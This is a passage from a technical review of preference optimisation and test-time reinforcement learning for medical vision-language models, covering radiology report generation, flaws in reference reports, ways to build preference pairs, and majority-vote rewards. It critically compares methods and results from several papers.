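KTO did best with CheXagent under either judge, but the methods' scores were close, most of the GREEN figures come from single runs, and Hein and colleagues tried only a few settings for each method. The choice of judge affected the CheXbert average more than the choice between DPO and KTO.

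The rise in GREEN from 0.249 to 0.328 is weak evidence of better reports, because GREEN was also used to pick the training pairs. CheXbert F1, which played no part in the reward, rose too. Surprisingly, it rose further, to 54.6, when the pairs were picked using BERTScore, which barely changes when a report falsely denies a finding. Hein and colleagues suggest that the models over-optimised GREEN more than BERTScore, and training with GREEN did lead CheXagent to write longer, more repetitive reports.

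Another explanation is that a crude score like BERTScore seems to separate the best of four drafts from the worst about as well as an elaborate one like GREEN, and DPO uses only the order of the two drafts. With GREEN as judge, the CheXbert average was about 65 for CheXagent's chosen reports and 47 for its rejected ones. With BERTScore, the averages were 65 and 46.

The result does not show that BERTScore is the better judge in general. With CheXagent-2, it left the CheXbert average unchanged, but this masked a serious drop in F1 from 0.28 to 0.07 for pneumonia and from 0.24 to 0.13 for consolidation, while F1 for pleural effusion rose from 0.72 to 0.75. With GREEN as judge, F1 for pneumonia rose to 0.33. A radiologist also marked the errors in 18 reports on three cases, and the models trained with GREEN looked better. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but the radiologist's review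 agrees with the pneumonia scores.

CheXagent-2 gained little from either judge. Of its four CheXbert values, only the micro-average over 14 observations improved by more than chance would explain, from 57.8 to 59.7. CheXagent-2 had less room to improve, and the test procedure may also have inflated the older model's gains. CheXagent sampled its test reports at random, while CheXagent-2 always chose the most likely next word. Preference training makes good drafts more likely, which helps more when the test report is sampled.

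Training on reports barely changed average accuracy on six other tasks, including identifying diseases and answering questions about an image. CheXagent went from 76.0% to between 75.4% and 76.2%, and CheXagent-2 stayed at 82.2%. Individual tasks varied more. With GREEN as judge, CheXagent-2 lost 2.7 percentage points on answering questions and gained 1.8 on a yes-or-no classification task.

Hein and colleagues describe their CheXbert scores as state of the art. They posted the work in 2024 and published it in July 2025. They compared their scores with those of models from 2023 and 2024, such as MAIRA-2, which averaged 52.3, so the claim does not cover later models.

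### New pairs in each round, and rejected reports from the archive

CheXalign builds its pairs once, from the starting model's drafts. As the model improves, those drafts resemble its current mistakes less. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeats the cycle three times, each time with pairs from the newest version of the model. It uses PromptMRG, a small model with about 220 million parameters that cannot write varied reports on one image, so the rejected report is a lower-scoring one that the model wrote for another image with the same disease labels.

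In each round, 10,000 pairs were selected using each of three scores (RadCliQ, RadGraph F1 and GREEN). The model's input also includes a weight for each score, so one model can favour any of the three. The loss requires a wider gap between the two reports when the other two scores also rate the chosen report as better, and a narrower gap when they disagree.

With all the weight on GREEN, the GREEN score rose from 0.289 to 0.326, 0.337 and 0.341 over the three rounds. CheXbert F1, which was not used to select pairs, went from 0.476 to 0.484, 0.486 and back to 0.484. By that measure, the second and third rounds improved little beyond the proxy reward. Putting the weight on RadGraph F1 instead worked better, and CheXbert F1 rose in every round, reaching 0.516. The name "self-alignment" overstates the method's independence, since every round still scores the drafts against radiologists' reports.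 Xiao and colleagues caution that these scores may not match what clinicians need.

In *RRG-DPO*, Liu, Wei and colleagues built preference pairs without drafts. The chosen report is the reference report, and the rejected one is a real report on another patient. To select the rejected report, the method uses a text encoder to retrieve the 20 training reports most similar to the reference, then takes the one whose 14 CheXbert labels differ most from the reference's. The rejected report therefore resembles the reference but gives the wrong diagnosis for this patient. Preparing all the data took under five hours and didn't require a large language model as judge.

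In tests with a model called EKAGen, the choice of rejected report determined whether F1 rose or fell. Using a random report from the archive lowered F1 from 0.380 to 0.359, probably because the model could distinguish such reports from the preferred ones without learning anything about the image. Choosing at random from the 20 similar reports raised F1 to 0.407, and choosing the one with the most conflicting labels raised it to 0.420.

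RRG-DPO also changes the loss. Most sentences in a rejected report may be true of the image, and plain DPO makes them less likely along with the false ones. RRG-DPO deletes the conflicting sentences and adds a penalty if the probability of the rest falls below its starting value. A similar penalty applies to the chosen report. The two penalties together brought F1 to 0.443. The gain is partly circular, because CheXbert both selects the rejected reports and supplies the labels for F1. RadGraph F1, which isn't used to select reports, rose only from 0.201 to 0.207.

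The method also worked on chest CT, where it raised F1 from 0.099 to 0.233 for one weak model and from 0.225 to 0.252 for another. This is some evidence that it works beyond X-rays, though still only on chest images. Its developers claimed a new state of the art on MIMIC-CXR after raising PromptMRG's F1 from 0.476 to 0.483. The iterative method reached 0.516 from the same starting model.

### What reference reports leave out

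All these methods treat the old report as the truth about the image. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having two radiologists read a set of CheXpert images afresh. The original reports did not mention 16 of the 142 pleural effusions the radiologists saw (11%), 21 of 55 cases of partial lung collapse, or atelectasis (38%), and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%). These rates are probably somewhat too high, since a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable. With only 32 cases, the true rate for enlarged hearts could also be anywhere from about 28% to 61%.

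Older comparisons found similar gaps. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest X-rays and another labeled the matching reports. In 24% of cases the report was labeled normal but the image was not, and in 19% the reverse was true. In *VisualCheXbert* (2021), Jain, Smit and colleagues measured an average F1 of only 0.47 to 0.56 between labels from reports and labels from images, depending on how they counted uncertain statements. Part of that disagreement arose because the radiologist who labeled the reports saw only the impression section.

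Most omissions from radiology reports are deliberate. Olatunji and colleagues found that radiologists usually leave out what does not affect the patient's care, such as age-related wear of the spine or a device that is meant to be there. According to Jain and colleagues, radiologists in intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Reports also include only some normal findings. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the reason for the exam drives which absent conditions a report mentions. Models that do not receive this reason, such as CheXagent, have to guess which absent conditions the reference report will list.

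A colleague who knows the context can read such a report correctly, but a training method that treats unmentioned findings as absent will misinterpret it. Kobayashi and colleagues showed the harm by deleting true findings from 10%, 20% and 30% of the positive reports in a clean dataset. For each image, they paired a draft that mentions the finding with a version that omits it, and used the report to label one of them as chosen. The more mentions they deleted, the more real findings the DPO-trained model missed.

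Their correction, PU-DPO, treats an unmentioned finding as unknown. Let $\ell^+$ be the loss for preferring the version with the finding, $\ell^-$ the loss for preferring the version without it, and $q$ the share of all images that truly show it. With perfect labels, the loss would be

$$q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}(\ell^+) + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{absent}}(\ell^-)$$

The reports do not reveal which images belong in the second average. But the average over all images is a mixture, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}(\ell^-) = q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}(\ell^-) + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{absent}}(\ell^-)$, so the unknown part can be replaced:

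$$q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}(\ell^+) - q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}(\ell^-) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}(\ell^-)$$

The averages over "present" images come from reports that mention the finding. In the test that deleted mentions, this kept sensitivity (the share of real findings the model reports) at about 0.76 even at the highest deletion rate.

The formula works only if $q$ is known and the mentioned cases are a fair sample of all cases, and the archive guarantees neither. On 500 real X-rays labeled by five radiologists, the correction recovered more omitted findings than plain DPO overall, though the sample was too small for certainty. It did not help with enlarged hearts, because the omitted cases differed systematically from the mentioned ones. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to estimate $q$, which would bring back some of the expert work that using old reports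 was meant to avoid.

### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Reference reports also often compare the image with earlier scans. In the MIMIC-CXR test reports used in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 4,749 of 11,448 lines contained a word that suggests an earlier scan, such as "unchanged" or "improved", though this keyword count is somewhat too high. Models learn to write such lines too. The paper's starting model wrote 1.34 of them per report without access to any earlier scan.

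A judge that compares texts can reinforce a model's habit of guessing how a finding has changed since an earlier image. GREEN counts a missing comparison as an error, so if the reference report describes the heart as "stable", a draft that includes "stable" as a guess can score higher than one that describes only what the image shows. After training with GREEN, CheXagent-2 still described hearts as "enlarged but stable".

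Banerjee and colleagues used preference pairs to discourage comparisons with earlier exams. They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports, deleting lines that contained only a comparison and rewriting lines that mixed a comparison with other content, so that "consolidation has worsened" became "consolidation is present". Each pair used the edited report as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They also tried a weighted DPO loss that multiplies the log probability of all unaffected lines by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

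| Training | Lines citing an earlier scan, per report | Reports with a major error (33 cases, expert reading) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning on the edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| Standard DPO ($\gamma$ = 1) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Weighted DPO ($\gamma$ = 0.5) | 0.28 | 85% |
| Weighted DPO ($\gamma$ = 0) | 0.39 | 70% |

Fine-tuning on the edited reports alone barely helped, although they were the same good examples used in the pairs, so the improvement came from the rejected reports. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier scans, so many remained in the chosen reports, but each still had fewer than its rejected counterpart. The strongest suppression may have reduced accuracy, though the rise from 64% to 85% amounts to seven reports. The pairs also did not improve overall accuracy. They correct a fault that someone has already identified, and here radiologists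 had helped compile the list of words that signal it.

### Errors and house style

Some reference reports are simply wrong. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, had three chest radiologists rate reports on 478 emergency patients in Seoul without knowing who or what had written them. For the hospital's own reports, 13.9% of the ratings found an unacceptable miss that mattered clinically, and 30.3% found a clinically significant miss of any kind. All the patients had also needed a CT scan, so these were probably harder cases than usual. One commercial model, AIRead, had an unacceptable miss in only 5.3% of ratings. (The study's authors include someone from the company behind it.)

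The median report at that hospital was five words long, while the average in the MIMIC-CXR validation set is 58. A model trained to match one hospital's reports would score poorly against the other's, even if it diagnosed every patient correctly.

Errors in the references matter more as models improve. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* presents Google's MedGemma, whose reports experts rated at least as good as the originals for 49% of abnormal images and 68% of normal ones. Suppose a reference has three correct findings but misses a nodule. Under GREEN, a draft with the same three findings scores 3/3, while a draft that also reports the nodule scores 3/4, because GREEN counts the nodule as a false finding. The better draft becomes the rejected report, so DPO trains the model to miss the nodule.

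## Building preference pairs without a reference report

Researchers can build a preference pair by corrupting a correct answer or repairing a flawed draft. Because they create the difference themselves, they know which answer is better and don't need to score either one against a reference report. Most of these methods still take the correct answer from a dataset that clinicians wrote, and only a few can start from the image alone.

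### Spoiling the answer or the image

*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains LLaVA-Med, an open medical vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on preference pairs in which the chosen response is the dataset's own report or answer. For the rejected response, the model generates several answers, and GPT-4o picks the one that most clearly contradicts the correct answer. If none is wrong enough, GPT-4o inserts false statements into the correct answer. For example, it might change "small left pleural effusion" to "large right pleural effusion". Such a pair teaches the model which statements are false for this image.

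The other kind of pair uses the same report but corrupts the image. MedKLIP, a model that links medical terms to regions of an X-ray, marks the area most likely to show disease, and that area is covered with random noise. The correct report is the chosen response with the original image and the rejected response with the noisy one. This trains the model to give the report a higher probability when the lesion is visible than when noise covers it.

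Some false answers are too absurd to teach much, such as one that places a gallstone in the lung. Zhu and colleagues therefore weight the pairs by clinical relevance. Several medical language models rate each false answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the image. Each model reads the previous rating and either accepts it or gives its own. If they have not agreed after five rounds, the average counts. For a noisy image, the rating is MedKLIP's confidence in the region it marked. After rescaling, the weight $s$ lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and the loss is

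$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[s \log \sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w, x) - \beta\rho(y_l, x^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(y, x)$ is the log-ratio from the DPO formula for answer $y$ and input $x$. In a text pair both inputs are the same ($x^* = x$), and in an image pair both answers are the same. The earlier DPO example had a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55. A weight of 1.25 raises that loss to 0.69 and a weight of 0.75 lowers it to 0.42, so the ratings can change a pair's influence only moderately.

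MMedPO was tested on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about medical images. On questions with fixed answers, it raised accuracy from 61.3% to 73.1% on SLAKE and from 64.0% to 66.5% on VQA-RAD. The best rival methods reached 70.5% and 65.1%, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues find that MMedPO improves report-generation scores by an average of 51.7% over earlier methods. The gains over the best rival in their own results are only 11% to 28%, and most shrink further when every model is fine-tuned first. BLEU on IU-Xray was then 24.00 for MMedPO and 23.95 for the runner-up. All the report scores also measure wording shared with the reference reports, and the MIMIC-CXR test had only 200 reports. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, where they reran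 MMedPO on a different model, R2GenGPT. The clinical content of its reports improved modestly, with CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR (the macro-average over 14 observations) rising from 0.389 to 0.420.

The relevance weights raised the average score for image pairs from 19.3 to 25.0 on IU-Xray, but only from 7.17 to 7.24 on MIMIC-CXR. Noise over the whole image worked nearly as well as noise on the lesion (24.88 against 25.00 on IU-Xray), so finding the lesion probably did not contribute much.

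### A random report as the rejected answer

*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) uses the report on file for each image as the chosen report and another patient's report, drawn at random from the same training batch, as the rejected one. The method uses neither false statements nor ratings.

Over a full training run, each report appears about equally often as the chosen report for its own image and as the rejected report for another patient's. The model therefore gains nothing by favoring certain wording and has to connect the text with the image, though a coarse connection may be enough. If only one of the two patients has a breathing tube, the model can tell the reports apart by the tube alone and learns little about subtle disease from the pair.

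Samokhin and colleagues tested five versions of three report models and reported gains of up to 5% on clinical metrics. Their main score was RadCliQ, inverted so that higher is better. It rose for all five versions on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, and the largest rise was from 0.626 to 0.673. On IU-Xray, where reports follow a different style, it fell for three of the five. They compared the models with their versions before this training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on the reference reports rather than from the random pairs.

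A radiologist also compared 100 pairs of reports and preferred the new model's in 33 cases and the old model's in 7, with 60 ties. This is encouraging, but it is one reader's opinion of one model. The new reports tend to contain more detail, which isn't always an improvement. One report that Samokhin and colleagues present as a success describes a large right pleural effusion and then a small to moderate one on the same side. In the RRG-DPO experiments of Liu, Wei and colleagues, using random reports as the rejected ones lowered F1, so the benefit does not extend to every model and score.

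### Cases that models write themselves

Self-training removes the need for a correct answer to every question. In *STLLaVA-Med* (2024), the model trains on existing conversations about medical images and learns to write both questions and answers. It then writes and answers its own questions about images. GPT-4o, a larger and stronger model, judges which answers are better, and DPO trains the model on those choices. The conference version, *Self-Training Large Language and Vision Assistant for Medical Question Answering* (2024), reports competitive results on three question-answering benchmarks with 9% of the medical data.

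These pairs teach the model to prefer what GPT-4o prefers. If GPT-4o misreads an image, the pair pushes the model towards the same mistake, so clinicians still have to check how accurate such judges are on medical images. The choice of judge seems to matter. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, STLLaVA-Med raised the score on SLAKE's open-ended questions from 44.3% to 48.7%, while a method in which the model judged its own answers lowered it to 42.6%. Plain DPO reached 49.3%.

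*MedGR2* (Zhi, Guo and Li, 2025) extends the idea to whole training cases. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.0 Flash receives a medical image and writes a question and a reasoned answer. A reward model with about 3 billion parameters scores each case, and only cases above a threshold enter the training set. A 7-billion-parameter model learns from them, first through fine-tuning and then GRPO. Its answers provide new comparisons for updating the reward model. The cycle ran three times, with about 50,000 new cases per cycle.

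The reward model decides which cases count as good medicine. It started from 2,000 preference pairs that came from GPT-4o, and it also learned from texts with fixed grades:

| Text | Grade |
|---|---|
| A radiologist's original report | 10 |
| The report with some words replaced by synonyms | 6 |
| An incoherent version with random phrases deleted | 0 |
| An irrelevant or hallucinated answer | −6 |

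The top three grades mostly reward text that reads like an intact report. A report with "left" changed to "right" reads just as well, and only the lowest grade could include an error of that kind.

The reward in the GRPO stage is 0.8 times the reward model's score, plus 0.2 if the final answer matches the one stored with the case, which may itself have come from Gemini. If the score keeps the scale of the grades, the match has little effect on the reward. For example, a wrong answer with a score of 6.3 gets a reward of 5.04, which is higher than the 4.8 + 0.2 = 5.0 for a right answer with a score of 6.0.

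On OmniMedVQA, a large benchmark with many types of medical image, fine-tuning on the filtered cases gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the original answers. GRPO raised it to 87.5%. The filter clearly selected useful cases, since the 2,000 with the highest scores worked better than 11,000 unfiltered ones. But the overall accuracy is hard to reconcile with the results for each image type. The model scored 65.0% on MRI, which makes up 42.8% of the training data, and 99.6% on CT, which makes up 20.6%. Its best score on any other type was 95.6%. Even if it had scored 95.6% on all the other types, its overall accuracy on a test set with the same mix would be only about 83%.

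### When style gives the answer away

A pair works as intended only if medical content is the easiest way to tell the two answers apart. Suppose the question is which lung is abnormal. The dataset's answer is "Left lung", and the model wrote "The image shows an abnormality located in the right lung, which may suggest an infection." DPO makes the short answer more likely relative to the long one. The model can do this by learning to recognise the abnormality on the left or by learning to be brief. Brevity is easier to learn because it works for nearly every pair in such a dataset. A model that has learned only brevity will answer "Right lung", which is still wrong.

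In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a model on pairs of answers, one from the dataset and one from the model itself. The model copied the length of the dataset's answers and became better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

They also checked which words the training had affected. Three models, trained from the same starting point with different methods, scored the same correct chest X-ray reports. The model trained with their own method, FIRE-MPO, had raised the probability of the medical words more than the other two in 59% of the reports. The MMedPO model had done so in 27% and the DPO model in only 14%, where chance alone would give each model a third.

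FIRE-MPO edits the model's own answer so that only the wrong words change. In the example above, the chosen answer would be the long sentence with "left" in place of "right", and only that word would count towards the preference. On SLAKE, plain DPO reached 62.0% when both answers followed the dataset's short style and 64.3% when the pairs were edited from the model's own answers. The full method reached 68.1%. Because so few words count towards the reward, the drift penalty is essential. Without it, the GREEN score on IU-Xray fell from 80.7 to 58.4 out of 100.

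Hu and colleagues apply the same principle to whole reports in a method named DPO-Clin. It extracts the findings from a draft and from the reference report and lists which ones are correct, invented, missing or wrongly marked as present or absent. GPT-4o uses the list to correct the draft while keeping its wording. The corrected draft is the chosen report and the original draft is the rejected one. (Kobayashi and colleagues likewise instruct their correcting model to use the clinician's report only as a source of facts.)

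GPT-4o's corrections improved the micro-averaged CheXbert F1 of RADAR, a strong report model, only when they were made with the list. Corrections without the list lowered F1 from 0.627 to 0.615, while corrections with it raised F1 to 0.645. The complete method reached 0.654. Using the original reference reports as the chosen ones lowered F1 to 0.642 and raised BLEU slightly, which is consistent with the model copying style.

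An easy safeguard before training is to test whether a classifier can tell chosen from rejected answers without the image. If its accuracy is well above 50%, the pairs contain a shortcut. Comparing the average lengths of the two sets would expose the simplest shortcut, a difference in length.

### Making the feedback depend on the image

Even with matched styles, a model can do well by writing a typical report. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a model that writes "No pneumothorax" is usually right even if it ignores the image.

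DPO-Clin counters this with a second image. It searches the training archive for an X-ray that looks similar but whose report agrees with the model's wrong draft. For the original image $x_1$, the corrected report $y_1$ is better than the draft $y_2$. For the retrieved image $x_2$, the order reverses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x_1,\, y_1 \succ y_2) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x_2,\, y_2 \succ y_1)$$

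A model that ignores the image has a margin of $m$ in the first term and $-m$ in the second. Its total loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where it is 2 × 0.69 ≈ 1.39. Preferring either text regardless of the image raises the loss; at $m = 0.3$, for example, it is 0.55 + 0.85 ≈ 1.41. In tests with R2GenGPT, macro-averaged F1 on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.389 to 0.420 with ordinary DPO and to 0.437 with the second image.

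FIRE-MPO reverses the preference using noise instead of another patient's scan. When noise covers the lesion, the loss favours the wrong answer, at a tenth of the usual weight, to discourage lucky guesses. This is an odd thing to teach, because the right response is to say that a hidden lesion can't be assessed. The average score over three datasets also rose only from 69.3 to 69.7, and the score on IU-Xray fell. In the same experiment, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tried MMedPO's arrangement, which prefers the correct answer with the clean image over the same answer with the noisy one. The average dropped to 66.3. A model can satisfy such a pair by recognising noise, without learning what the lesion looks like.

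Phrase-level grounding ties each statement to a place in the image. In *Phrase-grounded APO for Improving Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Mahmood and Syeda-Mahmood, 2026), a fact-checker tests the statements in a draft, and a language model uses the results to correct it. The corrected draft becomes the chosen report and the original becomes the rejected one. The loss also includes a term for location, so for "opacity in the left lower lobe", both the opacity and its position matter.

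This method needs no reference report for the image, so it can work on new patients while the report model is in use. Mahmood and Syeda-Mahmood say report quality improved by an average of 30–40% across several models. The improvement can only be as reliable as the fact-checker. The fact-checker can expose invented findings but not omitted ones, because it checks only the statements in the draft.

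A visual alignment reward builds the comparison with the image into the score. Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, use one in VALOR, which trains with a form of GRPO and needs no pairs. A frozen chest X-ray model turns the image and each draft into vectors and measures their similarity. The most similar draft gets a visual reward $r_{\text{vis}}$ of 1, the least similar gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The total reward is

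$$R = (1 - \lambda)\, R_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{vis}}$$

For four drafts with similarities of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10, the visual rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A similarity gap of 0.01 therefore changes the reward as much as a gap of 0.19.

Bose and colleagues describe the visual stage as self-supervised, but $R_{\text{text}}$ still compares each draft with the reference report. Training did not converge with only the visual reward ($\lambda = 1$), and high values of $\lambda$ pushed the model towards writing little except disease terms. With $\lambda = 0.5$, F1 rose from 61.9% to 63.7% on MIMIC-CXR and from 55.8% to 57.2% on IU-Xray. These gains are small, and the paper gives two different BLEU scores for VALOR on MIMIC-CXR (13.5 and 24.3).

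### Testing whether a model uses the image

The direct way to test whether a finished model uses the image is to change the image and keep everything else the same, most simply by replacing it with a blank one. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly with the real images and 65% with blank ones, most of its score comes from the wording of the questions and from patterns in which answers are common. A larger drop is harder to interpret, because a blank image is unlike the training data and that alone may disrupt the model.

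Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem. The tester chooses pairs of patients with different correct answers, then counts how often the model's answer changes with the image and how often it changes to the right one. For reports, the count should cover only the findings on which the two patients differ. "No pneumothorax" may be correct for both, so repeating it doesn't show whether the model used the image.

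Zhu et al., Hu et al. and Bose et al. support their claims of better grounding with attention maps for a few examples. These maps show how much weight the model gives each part of the image as it writes. Mohammadizadehsamakosh et al. measured attention across a benchmark and found that DPO barely changed it. After DPO, attention to the relevant region still faded in the model's later layers, while FIRE-MPO preserved more of it. But attention is weaker evidence than a swap test, because a model can give the left lung a lot of weight and still write the most common answer.

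### Where clinical knowledge still enters

| Method | Source of the better answer | Other clinical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| MMedPO | Dataset's answer or report | MedKLIP to find lesions; medical language models to rate relevance |
| Random DPO | Radiologist's report on the image | None |
| STLLaVA-Med | The model's own answers, judged by GPT-4o | Medical conversations for the first stage |
| MedGR2 | Gemini, filtered by the reward model | Radiologists' reports as the top grade |
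| FIRE-MPO | Draft corrected with the dataset's answer, or the draft itself if correct | A medical segmentation model to find lesions |
| DPO-Clin | Draft corrected with the facts in the reference report | A trained extractor of findings; an archive of images with reports |
| Phrase-grounded APO | Draft corrected after fact-checking | The fact-checker's training |
| VALOR | No fixed answer; rewards rank the drafts | Reference reports; a frozen chest X-ray model |

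Random DPO needs the fewest inputs, but one of them is a radiologist's report for every training image. STLLaVA-Med and phrase-grounded APO don't need these reports because they get their preference judgments from previously trained models.

The tools may also need new expert work for each kind of image. When Hu and colleagues moved DPO-Clin from chest X-rays to endoscopy, they had to retrain the extractor on text annotated by endoscopists, and they replaced MedKLIP with a model for endoscopic images. The adapted method raised F1 from 0.798 to 0.852 for telling normal cases from abnormal ones.

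## Rewarding a model when there is no answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning uses only a dataset's questions, without its answers or another model's judgment. The model answers each question many times, and an answer earns a reward if it agrees with most of the others. The method comes from work on mathematics problems, and much of the medical evidence so far is on written exam questions rather than images.

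### The majority answer as the answer key

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning. It samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most frequent one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and the training update uses 32 of the 64. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, but without their correct answers. In principle, a hospital could use this method to adapt a model to its own cases without labelling them.

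Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report that the method raised a small mathematics model's score from 46.8% to 53.7% on AMC competition problems and from 73.2% to 77.9% on the MATH500 set.

The gain is possible because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. If 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, the vote is almost always right. Training towards the majority answer can then raise the accuracy of single answers from 60% to nearly 100%, though the vote can hardly improve. Wang and colleagues followed one model through training with a variant of the method and found that its initial majority vote had already solved most of the problems it learned to solve.

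### When the most popular answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers a four-option question 100 times. The correct option is A, but B is more popular:

| Option | Answers | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 35 | 0 | −0.90 |
| B | 45 | 1 | +1.11 |
| C | 12 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D | 8 | 0 | −0.90 |

All 45 rewarded answers are wrong, so training makes the correct answer less likely, and B gets an even larger share of the votes in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this loop can end with the model giving the same wrong answer nearly every time, and finds that wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines another failure, in which the correct answer starts with a majority but loses it during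 training.

If the model has to write the answer itself, its mistakes usually vary. The 65 wrong answers might be a dozen different numbers, none of which occurs more than ten times, so the correct answer wins with 35 votes. Even when a wrong answer wins the vote, fewer wrong answers are rewarded. If 8 answers are correct and the most common mistake occurs 10 times, only those 10 are wrongly rewarded, and the other 82 wrong answers rightly earn nothing. GRPO partly offsets this benefit because it gives rare rewards a large advantage (+3.0 for each of the 10).

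### The same questions in two formats

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, found that majority-vote training stalls on medical multiple-choice questions. The average accuracy of single answers rose slightly, but the accuracy of the majority vote did not, and the answers became much more alike. The reason might be that medical questions are harder than mathematical ones, or that there are few options to choose from.

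To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues trained the same model on AMC mathematics problems in two formats, free-form and with four answer options, keeping the questions and training procedure the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

They also measured how well each format protects the model from wrong majorities. They took the share of answers that received the correct reward and subtracted the share of questions on which the majority was right. The result was 0.246 for free-form answers and 0.001 for questions with four options. A value near zero means that when the majority was wrong, hardly any answers were both incorrect and different from the majority's, and so correctly left unrewarded. Answers became more alike during training in both formats, but free-form answers converged on correct ones more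 often.

The experiment shows that the answer format alone can cause a collapse. The format may not explain the whole problem in medicine, where the effect was milder. Printed options change the task in other ways, for example by suggesting mistakes the model would not have made unprompted.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's starting ability also matters. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 72.4% to 76.1%, but cut that of a model with 1.5 billion from 39.5% to 10.9%. The smaller model also collapsed on free-form competition problems, of which it initially solved only 0.8%.

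### When agreement is informative

Wang and colleagues work out the case of two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a single answer is right and $m$ the (odd) number of answers sampled. For a positive number $\gamma$,

$$\rho \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{majority wrong}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

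With 201 answers, the majority is wrong at most 1.8% of the time when $\rho = 0.6$ and at least 98.2% of the time when $\rho = 0.4$. Sampling more answers makes the vote more stable but does not correct a wrong majority.

The model's most common answer is correct if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, which can be less than half the time when there are more than two possible answers. This is likely when mistakes have independent causes and lead to different answers, but it fails when they share a cause. For example, a model that has learned to mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung will probably do so in most of its answers about that image, so the answers agree because they share the same error. With a short list of options, even unrelated mistakes can make a wrong answer the most common one, because several faulty lines of reasoning can lead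 to the same option.

Wang and colleagues conclude that telling whether a firm majority is right or wrong generally requires outside supervision. In medicine, that means someone who knows the correct answers to at least a sample of the questions.

### Rewarding the weakest step

Fan and colleagues replaced the vote with a process reward model, a model that scores each step of an answer's reasoning. Their method, PROSE, samples 32 answers per question and trains with GRPO. The process reward model gives step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being correct, and the reward for the whole answer is the lowest of these:

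$$r = \min_i\, p_i$$

A response earns 0 if no final choice can be extracted from it. Without this rule, the model could earn high rewards for good reasoning that never reaches an answer.

The table shows the average accuracy of single answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose text model, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, DDXPlus, uses synthetic patients, and the other three come from medical exams.

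| Test set | Before training | Majority vote | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 0.636 | 0.672 | 0.724 |
| MedQA, four options | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.756 |
| MedMCQA | 0.556 | 0.573 | 0.623 |
| DDXPlus | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.635 | 0.671 | 0.740 |

The process reward model can also select the best of several answers without any training, but this worked less well. With 16 answers per question, selection reached an average of 0.700, while a plain vote among the PROSE-trained model's answers reached 0.749. For a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, selection did better, at 0.633 against 0.614. A weak model may occasionally produce a good answer but be unable to learn to do so regularly.

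The improvement carried over to other question sets, though less than it first appears. After training on five-option MedQA, the model's accuracy rose from 0.634 to 0.728 on four-option MedQA, but that set has the same exam questions with one fewer wrong option. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose only from 0.550 to 0.561. On DDXPlus, it rose from 0.657 to 0.723, but the untrained model scored 0.695 on DDXPlus in the main comparison, which would leave a gain of only 0.028.

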